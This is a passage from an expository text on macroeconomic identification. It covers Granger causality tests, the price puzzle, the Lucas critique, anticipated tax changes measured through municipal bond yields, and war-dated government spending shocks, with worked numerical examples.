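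In 1983, Bennett McCallum proposed an explanation that gives the central bank a larger role. If the Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and supplies whatever money people want at that rate, its decisions show up in the interest rate rather than in money. A VAR will then attribute the effects of monetary policy to the interest rate. On this reading, Sims's result shows that money is a poor measure of what the central bank does, and does not settle how powerful its decisions are.

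Cooley and LeRoy made a more general objection to using causality tests to judge policy. For an economist to predict the effect of changing money, something outside the model has to determine money. The Granger and Sims tests check only whether past income helps to forecast it. Let money be m and income be y, with

m = e₁ and y = γm + e₂

Suppose the noise terms e₁ and e₂ cannot be predicted from the past but are correlated. If this is because money has a further effect on income through e₂, so that e₂ = λe₁ + e₃, then a one-unit change in money changes income by γ + λ. A regression of income on money estimates this sum. But news of a coming boom could also cause the correlation by moving both money and income. The regression would still give γ + λ, although if a central bank changed money by one unit for unrelated reasons, income would change by only γ. No test on the past values of the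 two series can distinguish these cases.

Cooley and LeRoy still accept that causality tests can check theories. For example, if central bankers change the money stock on a whim, past income should not help to forecast money.

### A central bank that looks ahead

Sometimes the direction of causation is obvious. *The Money-Income Causality Debate*, a history of the dispute on the HET Website, repeats a joke attributed to Kaldor, who is said to have noticed that the money supply surges in December and declines in January, and announced that he had discovered the cause of Christmas. Shoppers need more money in December, and the banking system supplies it. *Does The Fed Cause Christmas?* (Carlstrom and Gamber, 1990), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, warns against concluding from the frequent correlation between money and output that one causes the other.

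Booms and recessions, unlike Christmas, have no fixed dates that economists can allow for. If the central bank acts on forecasts of them, the money stock and the interest rate will reflect information that the observer lacks.

Tobin saw a contradiction in Friedman's position. Friedman and other monetarists complained that the Federal Reserve had let the money supply rise in booms and fall in slumps. If so, the correlation between money and income largely reflects the central bank's response to the economy. Tobin said that using this correlation to guide policy was like noticing that shoe sales rise and fall with national income, and then fixing the growth of shoe production at 4% a year to make income grow at that rate.

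Interest rates give a clearer example of the problem. Higher rates should reduce inflation, but in many VARs prices keep rising for months or years after a central bank raises its rate. Sims pointed this out in 1992 in data for five large economies, and economists now call it the price puzzle. The usual explanation is that the bank raises rates because it foresees inflation. The higher rate slows the rise in prices but doesn't stop it, so an observer without the bank's forecast concludes that higher rates increase inflation. The observer may also wrongly suppose that the bank wanted prices to rise.

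Suppose a central bank learns a year ahead that inflation will be s points above its target unless it acts. It raises its interest rate by s + u, where u covers its other reasons for changing the rate. Each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point. Let s have a variance of 1 and u a variance of 0.25, and let the two be independent. An observer who regresses inflation on the interest rate will get these results, depending on what else is in the regression:

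| Information added to the regression | Estimated effect of one extra point on inflation |
|---|---|
| None | +0.30 |
| A poor indicator of s (error variance 1) | +0.17 |
| A good indicator of s (error variance 0.25) | −0.06 |
| The bank's own forecast | −0.50 |

With the good indicator, the estimate is no longer positive, so the puzzle disappears, but the estimate still misses almost nine-tenths of the true effect. A plausible sign therefore doesn't show that the observer has all the relevant information. Even the bank's own forecast helps only because the bank sometimes changes the rate for other reasons. If it never did, the forecast and the rate would move together exactly, and no regression could separate their effects.

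Economists often add an index of commodity prices as the indicator. Commodity buyers respond to news, so these prices can rise before others do. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, gives the example of Americans who read about a frost in Brazil and stockpile coffee before it becomes more expensive.

Adding commodity prices shrinks or removes the puzzle in many samples, but Michael Hanson found in 2004 that it persists in US data from 1959 to 1979. He also found that the indicators that forecast inflation best were not generally the ones that removed the puzzle, which suggests that the bank's foresight is not the whole explanation. In the same year, Christina and David Romer removed from the Federal Reserve's rate changes the part that its staff's forecasts could explain. After the remaining rate increases, prices barely changed for almost two years and then fell.

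The Romers could do this because the Federal Reserve had kept its forecasts. Leamer (1985) had urged economists to measure expectations directly, arguing that ordinary macroeconomic data are too weak to show both how people form expectations and how the rest of the economy works.

### A thermostat that works

The central bank in this example offsets only half of the inflation it foresees. If it offset all of that inflation, its effect would be hidden in a different way, as a thermostat's is.

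Suppose a household wants its room at 20°C, and each unit of fuel per hour keeps the room 5°C warmer than the air outside. The table compares a thermostat that corrects fully for the cold with one that corrects for only nine-tenths of it.

| Outside temperature | Fuel, full correction | Room temperature | Fuel, nine-tenths correction | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 4.0 | 20.0°C | 3.6 | 18.0°C |
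| 5°C | 3.0 | 20.0°C | 2.7 | 18.5°C |
| 10°C | 2.0 | 20.0°C | 1.8 | 19.0°C |
| 15°C | 1.0 | 20.0°C | 0.9 | 19.5°C |

With full correction, the room temperature never changes, so regressing it on fuel use gives a slope of zero, even though each unit of fuel warms the room by 5°C. With nine-tenths correction, the room is coldest when the household burns the most fuel, so the slope is about −0.6°C per unit, as if fuel cooled the room. The price puzzle arises in the same way, with the interest rate in place of fuel and inflation in place of cold.

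The correlations don't reveal what the household wants either. Fuel use follows the outside temperature perfectly, so an observer might think the household cares about the weather rather than the room. If the household wanted 18°C or 22°C instead, its average fuel use would change but every correlation would stay the same. The best clue to its aim is the room temperature, which stays constant while everything else varies.

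Foresight makes the record even more misleading. If the heating system uses the weather forecast to start an hour before the cold arrives, fuel use will help predict cold weather. A Granger test could then indicate that fuel causes cold outside and has no effect on the room. If the system controls the room temperature perfectly, adding the outside temperature to the regression would not reveal fuel's effect on the room, because the outside temperature determines fuel use exactly. The observer would need variation in fuel use unrelated to the weather, such as from an experiment that turns the heating off for a night.

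### Buiter's result

In *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1984), the economist Willem Buiter proved that, in a model with rational expectations, an economic policy instrument can fail to Granger-cause its target even though it is effective in controlling it. This holds for several kinds of decision rule, including the best possible one, and in some cases the target Granger-causes the instrument instead. Economists already knew from Thomas Sargent's work that an instrument can Granger-cause a target without being useful for controlling it, so a Granger test can mislead in both directions.

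A simpler model than Buiter's shows why. Let y be the gap between inflation and its target, and x the push that the central bank gives to inflation in the same period. Suppose four-fifths of each gap would carry over to the next period if the bank did nothing, and the bank tries to cancel this:

y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + x(t) + e(t)

x(t) = −0.8y(t−1) + u(t)

Here e is a surprise in inflation and u is an error by the bank, both unpredictable. Substituting the bank's rule into the first equation gives y(t) = u(t) + e(t), which nobody can forecast from the past. Past values of x therefore don't help predict y, so x does not Granger-cause y. Past values of y help predict x, because the bank responds to them. The observer would conclude that inflation drives the central bank and that the bank has no effect on inflation, when the bank's push keeps the gaps from lasting.

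Buiter replied to Granger's comment on his paper by making three concessions to "realism": policymakers may control their instruments imperfectly, which the original paper had already allowed for; they may have different information from the public; and their model of the economy may be wrong. He showed that his result still holds under all three changes, and concluded that Granger tests are uninformative about whether policy works.

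That conclusion is too broad if it means that instruments never Granger-cause the targets they control. Suppose the bank's push in the model above takes one period to affect inflation. The bank's errors then appear in x one period before they affect inflation, so past values of x help to predict y. A positive test would then be a sign of real control, but the observer would need to know the bank's rule and the timing of its effects to interpret the test correctly.

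Hernandez-Iglesias and Hernandez-Iglesias (1981), in *Causality and the Independence Phenomenon*, had earlier described a similar reversal, which they called "inverse causality". If the central bank adjusts money in response to income, a Granger test can show income leading money even when money affects income. They also studied money and prices in Spain, where the test found no link in either direction. In their model, the authorities adjusted money growth to past inflation so gradually that each month's inflation changed money growth by only about 6% of that month's inflation rate. With 120 months of data, the test could not detect a response below about 18%.

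They also applied the test to the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s and found that money and prices each helped to predict the other. They had expected this result if the German authorities followed a different rule for supplying money. The contrast fits their view that money affected prices in both countries and that the Spanish rule concealed this effect in Spain, but the countries had very different rates of inflation and may have differed in other ways too.

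## The investment tax credit and Lucas's critique

The comparison of Spain with Germany suggests that the relation between two series can depend on the government's rule. One reason is that the rule affects what people expect, and people adjust their behaviour to match. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general objection to how economists predicted the effects of government policy. They estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, put a proposed policy into the equations, and calculated what would follow. Lucas's argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

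1. The equations describe people's decision rules, the mappings from what people know to what they do.
2. People choose the decision rule that serves them best given what they expect, and what they expect depends on the rule the government follows.
3. So when the government changes its rule, people change their decision rules, and the equations change too.

Economists call this the Lucas critique. An equation can forecast well while the government's rule stays the same and still predict the effects of a new rule wrongly. Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast the next few quarters well, but noted that this was partly because forecasters adjusted their equations to fit recent errors.

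The argument does not show how much the equations change, and the change could be very small. It also depends on people noticing the new rule. If a government changes its policy without announcing any pattern, people find out gradually, and Lucas thought economists could not predict how they would respond. He concluded that economists can compare the effects only of rules that the public understands.

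### Firms that wait for a tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. With a 10% credit, a $100 machine costs the firm $90. Governments have used temporary credits to encourage firms to invest during a slump.

In Lucas's example, firms require a return of 14% a year and machines lose 15% of their value each year through wear. A firm decides whether to buy a machine by comparing what it will earn with the cost of owning it for a year. That cost is the price plus the required return, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. Without a credit, the cost for a $100 machine is $100 × 1.14 − $85, or $29.

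The value of a used machine depends on next year's credit, because buyers can choose a new machine instead. If new machines cost $90 after the credit, a used one is worth 85% of $90, or $76.50. Write r for the required return, d for the rate of wear, T for this year's credit and T′ for the credit that firms expect next year, both as fractions of the price. The yearly cost per dollar of equipment is then

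(1 + r)(1 − T) − (1 − d)(1 − T′)

Suppose a credit that is off this year has probability q of being on next year, and one that is on has probability p of staying on. Firms know both probabilities. The table shows the yearly cost of a $100 machine for a 10% credit under three versions of this rule.

| Government's rule | Cost when the credit is off | Cost when it is on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
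| Firms never expect a credit, but once on it is permanent (q = 0, p = 1) | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On every second year (q = 1, p = 0) | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In the model, the amount of equipment firms want falls in proportion to the rise in this cost. Switching on the credit therefore increases investment about 4.5 times as much under the second rule as under the first, and about 7 times as much under the third. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect investment by assuming that firms expected every change to be permanent. Lucas concluded that the stimulus from a temporary credit could be several times larger than their estimates.

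Part of the difference comes from firms delaying purchases before the credit. A firm that buys a machine for $100 just before a credit will own a machine that competes with $90 machines a year later. This expected loss raises the yearly cost by $8.50 if the credit is certain, and by $1.70 if there is a one-in-five chance of it. Comparing years with and without the credit therefore overstates how much investment the credit adds. Under the second rule, the average cost over the whole cycle is $28.52, only $0.48 less than if there were never a credit. Firms mostly move their purchases into the years with the credit, which is what a government fighting a slump wants.

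If firms learn of a credit a year ahead, perhaps while the legislature is still debating it, investment falls first and the credit follows. An observer who doesn't know what firms have heard may wrongly conclude that the fall caused the government to introduce the credit, which is plausible because governments do respond to slumps in this way. The firms want machines as much as before and are waiting for a lower price, but the observer may also think that they have lost interest in buying them.

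Lucas offered the ratios only as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratios. They also depend on the length of a period. If firms could adjust within a quarter and the credit alternated every quarter, the same formula would give a ratio of about 28. Lucas also could not use the model to estimate the effect of the US credit of 1962, because the policy was new. Firms had no past record to learn the government's rule from, and economists could not tell what rule firms expected.

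### Recovering tastes from spending

Lucas's consumption example shows how an observer might predict behaviour under a new rule. It starts from Friedman's idea that people spend according to their permanent income. Let y be actual income, c consumption and β the discount factor. Permanent income is

yₚ(t) = (1 − β) × the sum over years i = 0, 1, 2, … of βⁱE[y(t+i)]

and consumption is c(t) = k·yₚ(t) + u(t), where k is the share of permanent income that people spend and u is noise.

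To forecast their income, people need to know how much of a change will last. The economist John Muth studied the case where income has a lasting part, which changes by random steps, and a transitory part, which affects only one year. The best forecast for every later year is then a weighted average of present and past income, in which the weight shrinks by a factor λ for each year further back. If most changes in income are transitory, λ is close to one and people average over many years. Putting this forecast into the formula for permanent income gives

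c(t) = k(1 − βλ)y(t) + kβ(1 − λ)[λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …] + u(t)

Suppose k is 0.9, β is 0.95 and λ is 0.5. An observer who regresses consumption on income finds that people spend about 47 cents of an extra dollar in the first year. The regression predicts that a $1,000 tax cut will increase first-year spending by about $470, whatever people know about it. If the government announces that the cut is permanent and people believe it, they will spend $900 more. If it announces a single payment of $1,000, they will spend only $45 more.

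The regression's error shrinks in the years after a permanent cut, as the higher income enters the average. Lucas showed that the error never disappears if the government instead increases people's income by a steadily growing amount.

*The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy* (Taylor, 2013) applied the idea to the US government's 2008 tax rebates. In monthly data from 2000 to 2008, an extra dollar of ordinary disposable income was associated with about 21 cents more spending in the same month, and an extra dollar of rebate with about 5 cents more. The rebate estimate has a standard error of more than 5 cents, so the true effect could be zero. The smaller estimate for rebates fits the theory, but the rebates came once, during a recession, and other events may have reduced spending in the same months.

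To predict the response to a new policy, the observer needs k and β, which describe tastes, separately from λ, which describes income. The observer cannot separate β from λ using the 47 cents, because that figure depends on their product. A patient person with a β of 0.95 and a λ of 0.5 spends 47 cents of an extra dollar, and so does an impatient person with a β of 0.6 and a λ of 0.79.

The income record contains information about λ, but fifty years of data would hardly distinguish a λ of 0.5 from one of 0.79, because successive yearly changes in income have a correlation of −0.40 in the first case and −0.49 in the second. The spending record helps, because the weight on last year's income is 0.21 for the patient person and 0.09 for the impatient one. But the observer can infer λ from those weights only by assuming that income follows Muth's process, and needs the income record to check that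 assumption.

Economists therefore estimate the income and spending equations together and require λ to be the same in both. This requirement, called a cross-equation restriction, helps to identify people's tastes. If it fails, that counts against the theory. It would fail, for example, if people knew about coming promotions or layoffs that past income doesn't reveal.

Sargent shows in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* how ignoring such a restriction can lead to a false conclusion about what affects behaviour. In the 1960s Robert Solow and James Tobin tested the natural rate hypothesis, which in its simplest form holds that only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. They assumed that people forecast inflation as a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that add up to one. Suppose that only three-tenths of each year's inflation tends to carry over to the next, and that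 people know this. Suppose also that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and that expected inflation has no effect. Regressing unemployment on inflation would then give coefficients of −0.5 on this year's inflation and +0.15 on last year's. Under Solow and Tobin's assumption, these coefficients would imply that each point of expected inflation lowers unemployment by 0.35 points, so they would wrongly reject the hypothesis. Using the weight of 0.3 from the inflation record gives the correct effect of zero.

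### Rival theories that fit equally well

Even a careful observer may be unable to choose between theories if the government has followed only one rule. In *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, Sargent (1976) proved that, under general conditions, a model in which money itself affects output and a model in which only unexpected changes in money do so can fit the data from any single rule equally well.

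A small example shows why. Let y be the gap between output and its normal level and m the change in money, and suppose the central bank follows the rule

m(t) = −0.4y(t−1) + e(t)

where e is unpredictable. People who know the rule expect money to change by −0.4y(t−1), so the surprise is m(t) + 0.4y(t−1). Compare two theories:

Money matters: y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) + u(t)

Only surprises matter: y(t) = 0.4y(t−1) + [m(t) + 0.4y(t−1)] + u(t)

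The second equation simplifies to the first, so no amount of data from this regime can distinguish them. But in the first theory the central bank's rule halves the share of each gap that lasts into the next period, while in the second it has no effect on how long gaps last.

Now suppose the bank doubles its response, so that m(t) = −0.8y(t−1) + e(t), and people know this.

| | Old rule | New rule |
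|---|---|---|
| Share of each gap that lasts, if money matters | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share of each gap that lasts, if only surprises matter | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coefficient on y(t−1) in a regression of output on y(t−1) and m(t), if money matters | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same coefficient, if only surprises matter | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The theories now make different predictions. An observer can estimate each equation before and after the change and see which stays the same.

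Salih Neftci and Sargent did this with US data. They found that the rule for money changed in 1965 and tested whether each equation was stable across the change. They rejected stability at the 0.2% level for the equation with money itself. For the equation with surprises, the level was 6.2%, just short of the usual threshold for rejection. In data from 1919 to 1940, with a change of rule after 1929, the levels were 0.8% and 7.6%. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular". It favours the theory about surprises, but only slightly, since that equation nearly failed the stability test both times.

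The problem also arises in newer models. Martin Beraja described two models of the economy that produce the same data under one interest rate rule, although only one has firms that borrow to cover their running costs. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) corrects some figures in his example and confirms that the models make different predictions when the central bank stops responding to output.

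### Testing the critique

Most tests of the Lucas critique check whether an equation changed when policy did. Econometricians call a variable super exogenous for an equation if the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. Suppose an economist has an equation for how much money people hold, given their income, prices and interest rates. The economist finds a date when interest rates began to behave differently and checks whether the equation changed at the same time. If it did not, people seem to have kept the same decision rule, contrary to Lucas's prediction.

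Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also applied the test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom and rejected the critique there, as numerous other studies had for other equations. T. D. Stanley's meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concludes that the apparent support comes from badly specified models and from how researchers treat expectations, and that it vanishes once the questionable models are discounted.

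These reviews do not count how many tests could have detected a change. Estrella and Fuhrer noted in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* that economists had put relatively little effort into testing the critique.

A test can easily miss a real change. Suppose the variance of transitory income doubles in the consumption example. People should give less weight to this year's income, so λ rises from 0.5 to 0.61 and first-year spending out of an extra dollar falls from 47 to 38 cents. If the before and after estimates each have a standard error of 5 cents, a test at the 5% level will detect the change only about a quarter of the time.

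Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with a simulated economy in which the critique is quantitatively important, and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that a change of rule can also alter the size of the random errors, which the usual tests assume stays the same. When the Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation around 1980, for example, output and inflation also became less volatile. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, ignoring the change in error size made the tests much less likely to detect changed coefficients. After they corrected for it, they found unstable coefficients in actual US data.

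Simulations like these show that the earlier results are weak evidence against the critique. They cannot show that the critique holds in a real economy, because their designers built it into the simulations. Lubik and Surico's result for actual data is more informative, though something other than the new rule could have changed the coefficients. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Lindé's result with that of Glenn Rudebusch, who found in 2005 that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy.

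The same review discusses the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or output, which has become flatter in recent decades. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro attribute this to central banks, which now offset the swings in spending that used to move inflation and output together. The estimated relation thus changed with the policy rule, as Lucas concluded. But this could happen even if firms set their prices exactly as before, for the same reason that an observer can learn little about a room with a good thermostat from its fuel use. A changed equation therefore does not by itself show that people changed their decision rules.

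### Predicting the effects of a new rule

Lucas's solution was to estimate tastes and technology and then work out how people would behave under the new rule. This requires a complete model, and the prediction may be wrong if the model is. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed instead using evidence on policy shocks, which are changes in policy unrelated to the state of the economy. They simulate a new interest rate rule by adding a surprise in each period that moves the rate to where the rule would put it. But people in the simulation never come to expect the new rule.

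McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, solve this problem with news shocks, which are announcements of future changes in the interest rate. Suppose an economist wants to know what would have happened after a rise in oil prices if the central bank had not changed its interest rate. The first three rows of this invented example are estimates, in percentage points, from data under the existing rule.

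| | Rate, this year | Rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price rise under the existing rule | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Rate rise announced now for next year | 0 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Oil price rise with the rate held constant | 0 | 0 | +2.7 | +1.3 |

The economist gets the last row by subtracting the second and third rows from the first. With Sims and Zha's method, the economist would instead subtract one surprise this year and another next year, which gives inflation of 2.3 this year rather than 2.7. The difference of 0.4 arises because firms and households that expect a low rate next year already behave differently this year. For a rule that ties the rate to inflation, the economist solves one equation per period to find how large each shock must be for the rule to hold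 both now and in people's expectations.

The method relies on two main assumptions, but it doesn't require a model of people's tastes or knowledge of the existing rule. The first assumption is that policy affects people only through the path they expect the interest rate to take, so a given path has the same effect whether it comes from a rule or from shocks. Many standard models satisfy this assumption. It fails if people learn about the economy from the central bank's decisions, for example if firms take a rate rise as a sign that the bank expects inflation.

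The other assumption is linearity, meaning that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state of the economy. McKay and Wolf therefore consider the method less suitable for changes such as a new inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) similarly argues that such assumptions limit when a method applies and do not resolve the Lucas critique in general.

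Exact answers would require a separate shock for every future period, and economists have only a few. McKay and Wolf choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to the new rule. They used two US series. Christina and David Romer's shocks move interest rates briefly, while Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's move them more gradually. McKay and Wolf used both to study how the economy would respond to a technology shock that discourages investment. They could closely reproduce several rules, including one that targets the total money value of output. They could not reproduce a constant interest rate, the rule in the example above, because the rate still fell considerably in their best approximation.

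In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) studied how much this shortage of shocks matters. Most of the evidence concerns short-lived changes in interest rates, so they used models only to extend it to longer-lasting ones. The models changed the answers little for two questions: whether the Federal Reserve could have made the postwar economy more stable, and what it would have done in the Great Recession if rates could have gone below zero.

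The choice of model mattered much more for the inflation that began in 2021. If firms look far ahead when they set prices, the Federal Reserve could have reduced inflation immediately, with little or no short-run loss of output, by promising higher rates later. If firms give little weight to the distant future, the promise would not have worked. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes, so we can't tell from that evidence how far ahead firms look. It made little difference whether the models had one typical household or many different ones.

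A central bank that uses these methods also has to allow for errors in the estimated effects. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) uses data up to the end of 2005 to calculate the best path for the US interest rate over eight quarters from the start of 2006. It compares a method that treats the estimates as exact with a Bayesian method that averages over their uncertainty. Under the Bayesian method, the rate rises at first and then partly falls back, whether the Federal Reserve announces its plans or surprises people each quarter. Under the other method, the paths in the two cases are quite different. If the Federal Reserve relied on surprises, both methods' paths would require large ones several quarters in a row, and Kitagawa and Martinalli doubt that people would have kept being surprised.

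## Tax changes and wars known in advance

Governments usually give warning before they change taxes. Ronald Reagan promised lower taxes when he announced his candidacy for US president in November 1979. Congress passed the cuts in August 1981 and phased them in until the start of 1984, so households and firms had about four years to act before the cuts took full effect.

Share prices respond to news at once, but firms and households may change their investment only a little when they hear the news and much more later. Inferring what people knew from their investment may therefore be harder than inferring it from share prices, as Campbell and Shiller did.

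### A tax announced two quarters ahead

Leeper, Walker and Yang (2011), in *Foresight and Information Flows*, show the difficulty in a small model. Each quarter a household divides its output between consumption and capital, which produces output in the next quarter and then wears out. The government taxes output at an average rate of 25% and returns the revenue as a fixed payment. The household learns each quarter's exact tax rate two quarters in advance.

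Write k(t) for capital, a(t) for a surprise in productivity and ε(t) for the tax news that arrives in quarter t, all as percentage differences from their normal levels. The household's decision rule is then

k(t) = αk(t−1) + a(t) − κ[ε(t−1) + θε(t)]

Here α is capital's share of output, κ sets the overall size of the response, and θ equals αβ(1 − tax rate), where β is the discount factor. If α is 0.36, β is 0.99 and the tax rate is 0.25, then θ is about 0.27 and κ is about 0.24.

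Last quarter's news affects capital almost four times as much as this quarter's. Last quarter's news is about next quarter's tax, which falls on the output of the capital that the household is choosing now. This quarter's news is about the tax one quarter later, which the household discounts more heavily. A one-quarter tax change that came without warning would not affect capital at all in this model, because the capital it fell on would already be in place.

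If productivity never changes, an observer who has only a long record of capital can work out the sum in the brackets for every quarter. To find a quarter's news, the observer must subtract the previous quarter's news from that sum and divide by θ. The previous quarter's news has to be found the same way, and so on back to the start of the record, where the observer has to guess. Since θ is 0.27, each division multiplies the error in that guess by 3.7, so after a year it is nearly 200 times as large. The error grows because θ is below one, which follows from people discounting the future. If θ were above one, the error would shrink and a long record would reveal the news.

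A vector autoregression (VAR) gives an answer anyway, but the wrong one. The series ε(t−1) + θε(t) has the same variance, and the same correlation between successive quarters, as a series e(t) + θe(t−1) in which the newest shock matters most. Past capital fits both descriptions equally well. The VAR always yields the second one, because it defines a shock as the error in forecasting capital from its own past. In terms of the true news, the observer's shock is

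e(t) = 0.27ε(t) + 0.93ε(t−1) − 0.25ε(t−2) + 0.07ε(t−3) − …

About 86% of the variance in what looks to the observer like a surprise comes from news the household heard last quarter, and only 7% comes from this quarter's news.

When the household forecasts next quarter's capital, it already knows the news that will matter most, so its only forecast error is the small term θε. The observer knows neither that news nor θε. With the same numbers, the variance of the observer's forecast error is therefore 1/θ², or about 14, times the household's.

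The table shows how capital responds to news that the tax rate will rise by a tenth, from 25% to 27.5%, for one quarter. The observer's column shows the estimated response to a shock of the same size, counted from the quarter in which the observer detects the shock.

| Quarters since the shock | Actual response of capital | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 1 | −2.7% | −1.5% |
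| 2 (the tax rises) | −1.0% | −0.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% | −0.2% |

The observer finds that capital falls most at once and then recovers, as if nobody had seen the tax coming.

Economists call shocks fundamental for a set of series if the present and past values of the series are enough to recover them. Tax news in this model is non-fundamental for capital. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent analysed such cases in general in 1991, and Leeper and colleagues build on their work. Hansen and Sargent separated two reasons why the same data can fit different sets of shocks. The first, familiar to users of VARs, is that the forecast errors for, say, taxes and output are mixtures of several underlying shocks. Economists need assumptions to unmix them, such as that taxes cannot respond to output within a quarter. The second is that the actors' news may not be in the mixture at all, because the actors know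 more than the series contain. The observer then needs more information, since better assumptions for unmixing the errors cannot help.

The obvious variable to add is the tax rate, but it changes two quarters after the news. Leeper and colleagues found that a vector autoregression of capital and the tax rate shows capital not responding to taxes when tax and productivity shocks are equally variable. When productivity shocks are much smaller, capital appears to rise after a tax increase. In this model, the observer could recover the true news by pairing each quarter's capital with the tax rate two quarters later. That requires knowing that people had exactly two quarters' notice, and with real legislation the notice varies between bills.

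Foresight also reverses the order in a Granger test, as it did for umbrellas and rain. If the household has one quarter's notice, a fall in capital helps predict a higher tax rate in the next quarter, while past tax rates do not help predict capital.

### Errors in larger models

To see how much this could matter in practice, Leeper and colleagues used two standard models of the US economy. Prices adjust freely in the real business cycle model and slowly in the new Keynesian one. They calculated the true effect of a tax rise on output and the effect an observer would estimate using a VAR that ignores foresight. If people in the models had no foresight, the observer's estimates would have been exactly right.

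They also varied how the news arrives. While a bill is before the legislature, people learn a little each month about its chances and its final form. Once it has passed, they know the future rates for certain. The table gives the change in output, in dollars, for each dollar of extra tax revenue at its peak.

| Model and type of notice | True effect when the news arrives | Estimate | True effect two years later | Estimate |
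|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real business cycle, gradual news over six quarters | +0.19 | −0.31 | −1.48 | −1.27 |
| Real business cycle, two years' certain notice | +0.09 | −1.44 | −1.51 | −0.82 |
| New Keynesian, gradual news over six quarters | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.48 | −0.57 |
| New Keynesian, two years' certain notice | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

In the second row, output rises slightly when people hear of the tax, but the observer estimates a large fall. The error is more than 1,600% by Leeper and colleagues' calculation, largely because the true effect is close to zero. The errors two years later are more informative. With two years' notice, the observer misses almost half of the true effect in one model and three-quarters of it in the other. With gradual news in the new Keynesian model, the estimate is only about a fifth too large.

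The observer in these calculations had plenty of data. The VAR for the new Keynesian model included output, investment, consumption, hours of work, government debt, inflation and the interest rate, among other series. Several of these respond to expectations, but they respond slowly and are also affected by many other things.

### Tax news in bond yields

Leeper and colleagues' remedy is a financial price that responds to tax news directly. US states and cities issue municipal bonds, and their interest is exempt from federal income tax. If a Treasury bond yields 5% and an equally safe municipal bond yields 3.75%, an investor who pays tax at 25% earns the same from both. The two yields therefore imply a tax rate:

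implicit tax rate = 1 − (municipal yield ÷ Treasury yield)

The implicit tax rate on a bond that lasts several years is a weighted average of the tax rates investors expect over its life. Suppose investors expect a 25% rate for the next five years, then hear that it will rise to 35% after two years. The implicit rate on a five-year bond rises from 25% to about 31% as soon as they hear, two years before anyone pays the higher tax. The observer does not have to assume how far ahead people look or how the news reached them.

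Leeper and colleagues added the implicit rate to Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti's well-known VAR of US taxes, government spending and output. Past values of those three series did not help forecast the implicit rate, as we would expect if bond investors already knew what the series contained. Blanchard and Perotti had allowed for one quarter of foresight and found little sign that expected tax changes affect output. With the implicit rate in the VAR, news of higher taxes raised output for about three years before it began to decline. After a year, the gain reached about 19 cents per dollar of expected revenue, while an unexpected tax rise of a dollar lowered output by $1.15.

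News of a future tax rise can increase output, because people who expect to be poorer work more and because people prefer to work and invest while rates are still low. The reverse happens before a tax cut. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn report in *Understanding the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated Tax Policy Shocks* that output, investment and hours worked fall between the announcement of a tax cut and its start, then rise. The firms in Lucas's example also waited for the tax credit.

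The bond measure is imperfect because the gap between the yields also depends on how safe municipal bonds are and how easily investors can sell them. Yields on long-term municipal bonds predict tax changes less accurately than those on short-term ones, for reasons economists have not settled, so Leeper and colleagues used only one-year and five-year maturities. The result for output is not robust. When they added the implicit rate to a larger VAR by Andrew Mountford and Harald Uhlig, news of higher taxes lowered output at first, though it still raised business investment for several quarters.

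### Dating wars from a business magazine

Government spending raises the same problem, and economists disagree even about whether it makes households spend more or less. When the government buys more tanks, households eventually pay for them in taxes. In neoclassical theory they feel poorer, so they spend less and work more, and the extra supply of labour lowers wages. In some Keynesian models the purchases raise incomes enough for households to spend more. The usual VAR treats any government spending it does not predict as a surprise, because it assumes that governments cannot adjust their spending to the economy within a quarter. In these VARs, consumption and wages rise after a surprise increase in spending. In 1998 Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro used the dates of wars instead and found that both fall.

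Ramey (2011) traced the disagreement to timing in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*. When a military build-up begins, the Pentagon takes months to decide which weapons it needs and more months to choose contractors, who then take years to deliver. Households can learn of the coming expense from newspapers long before the government pays for it.

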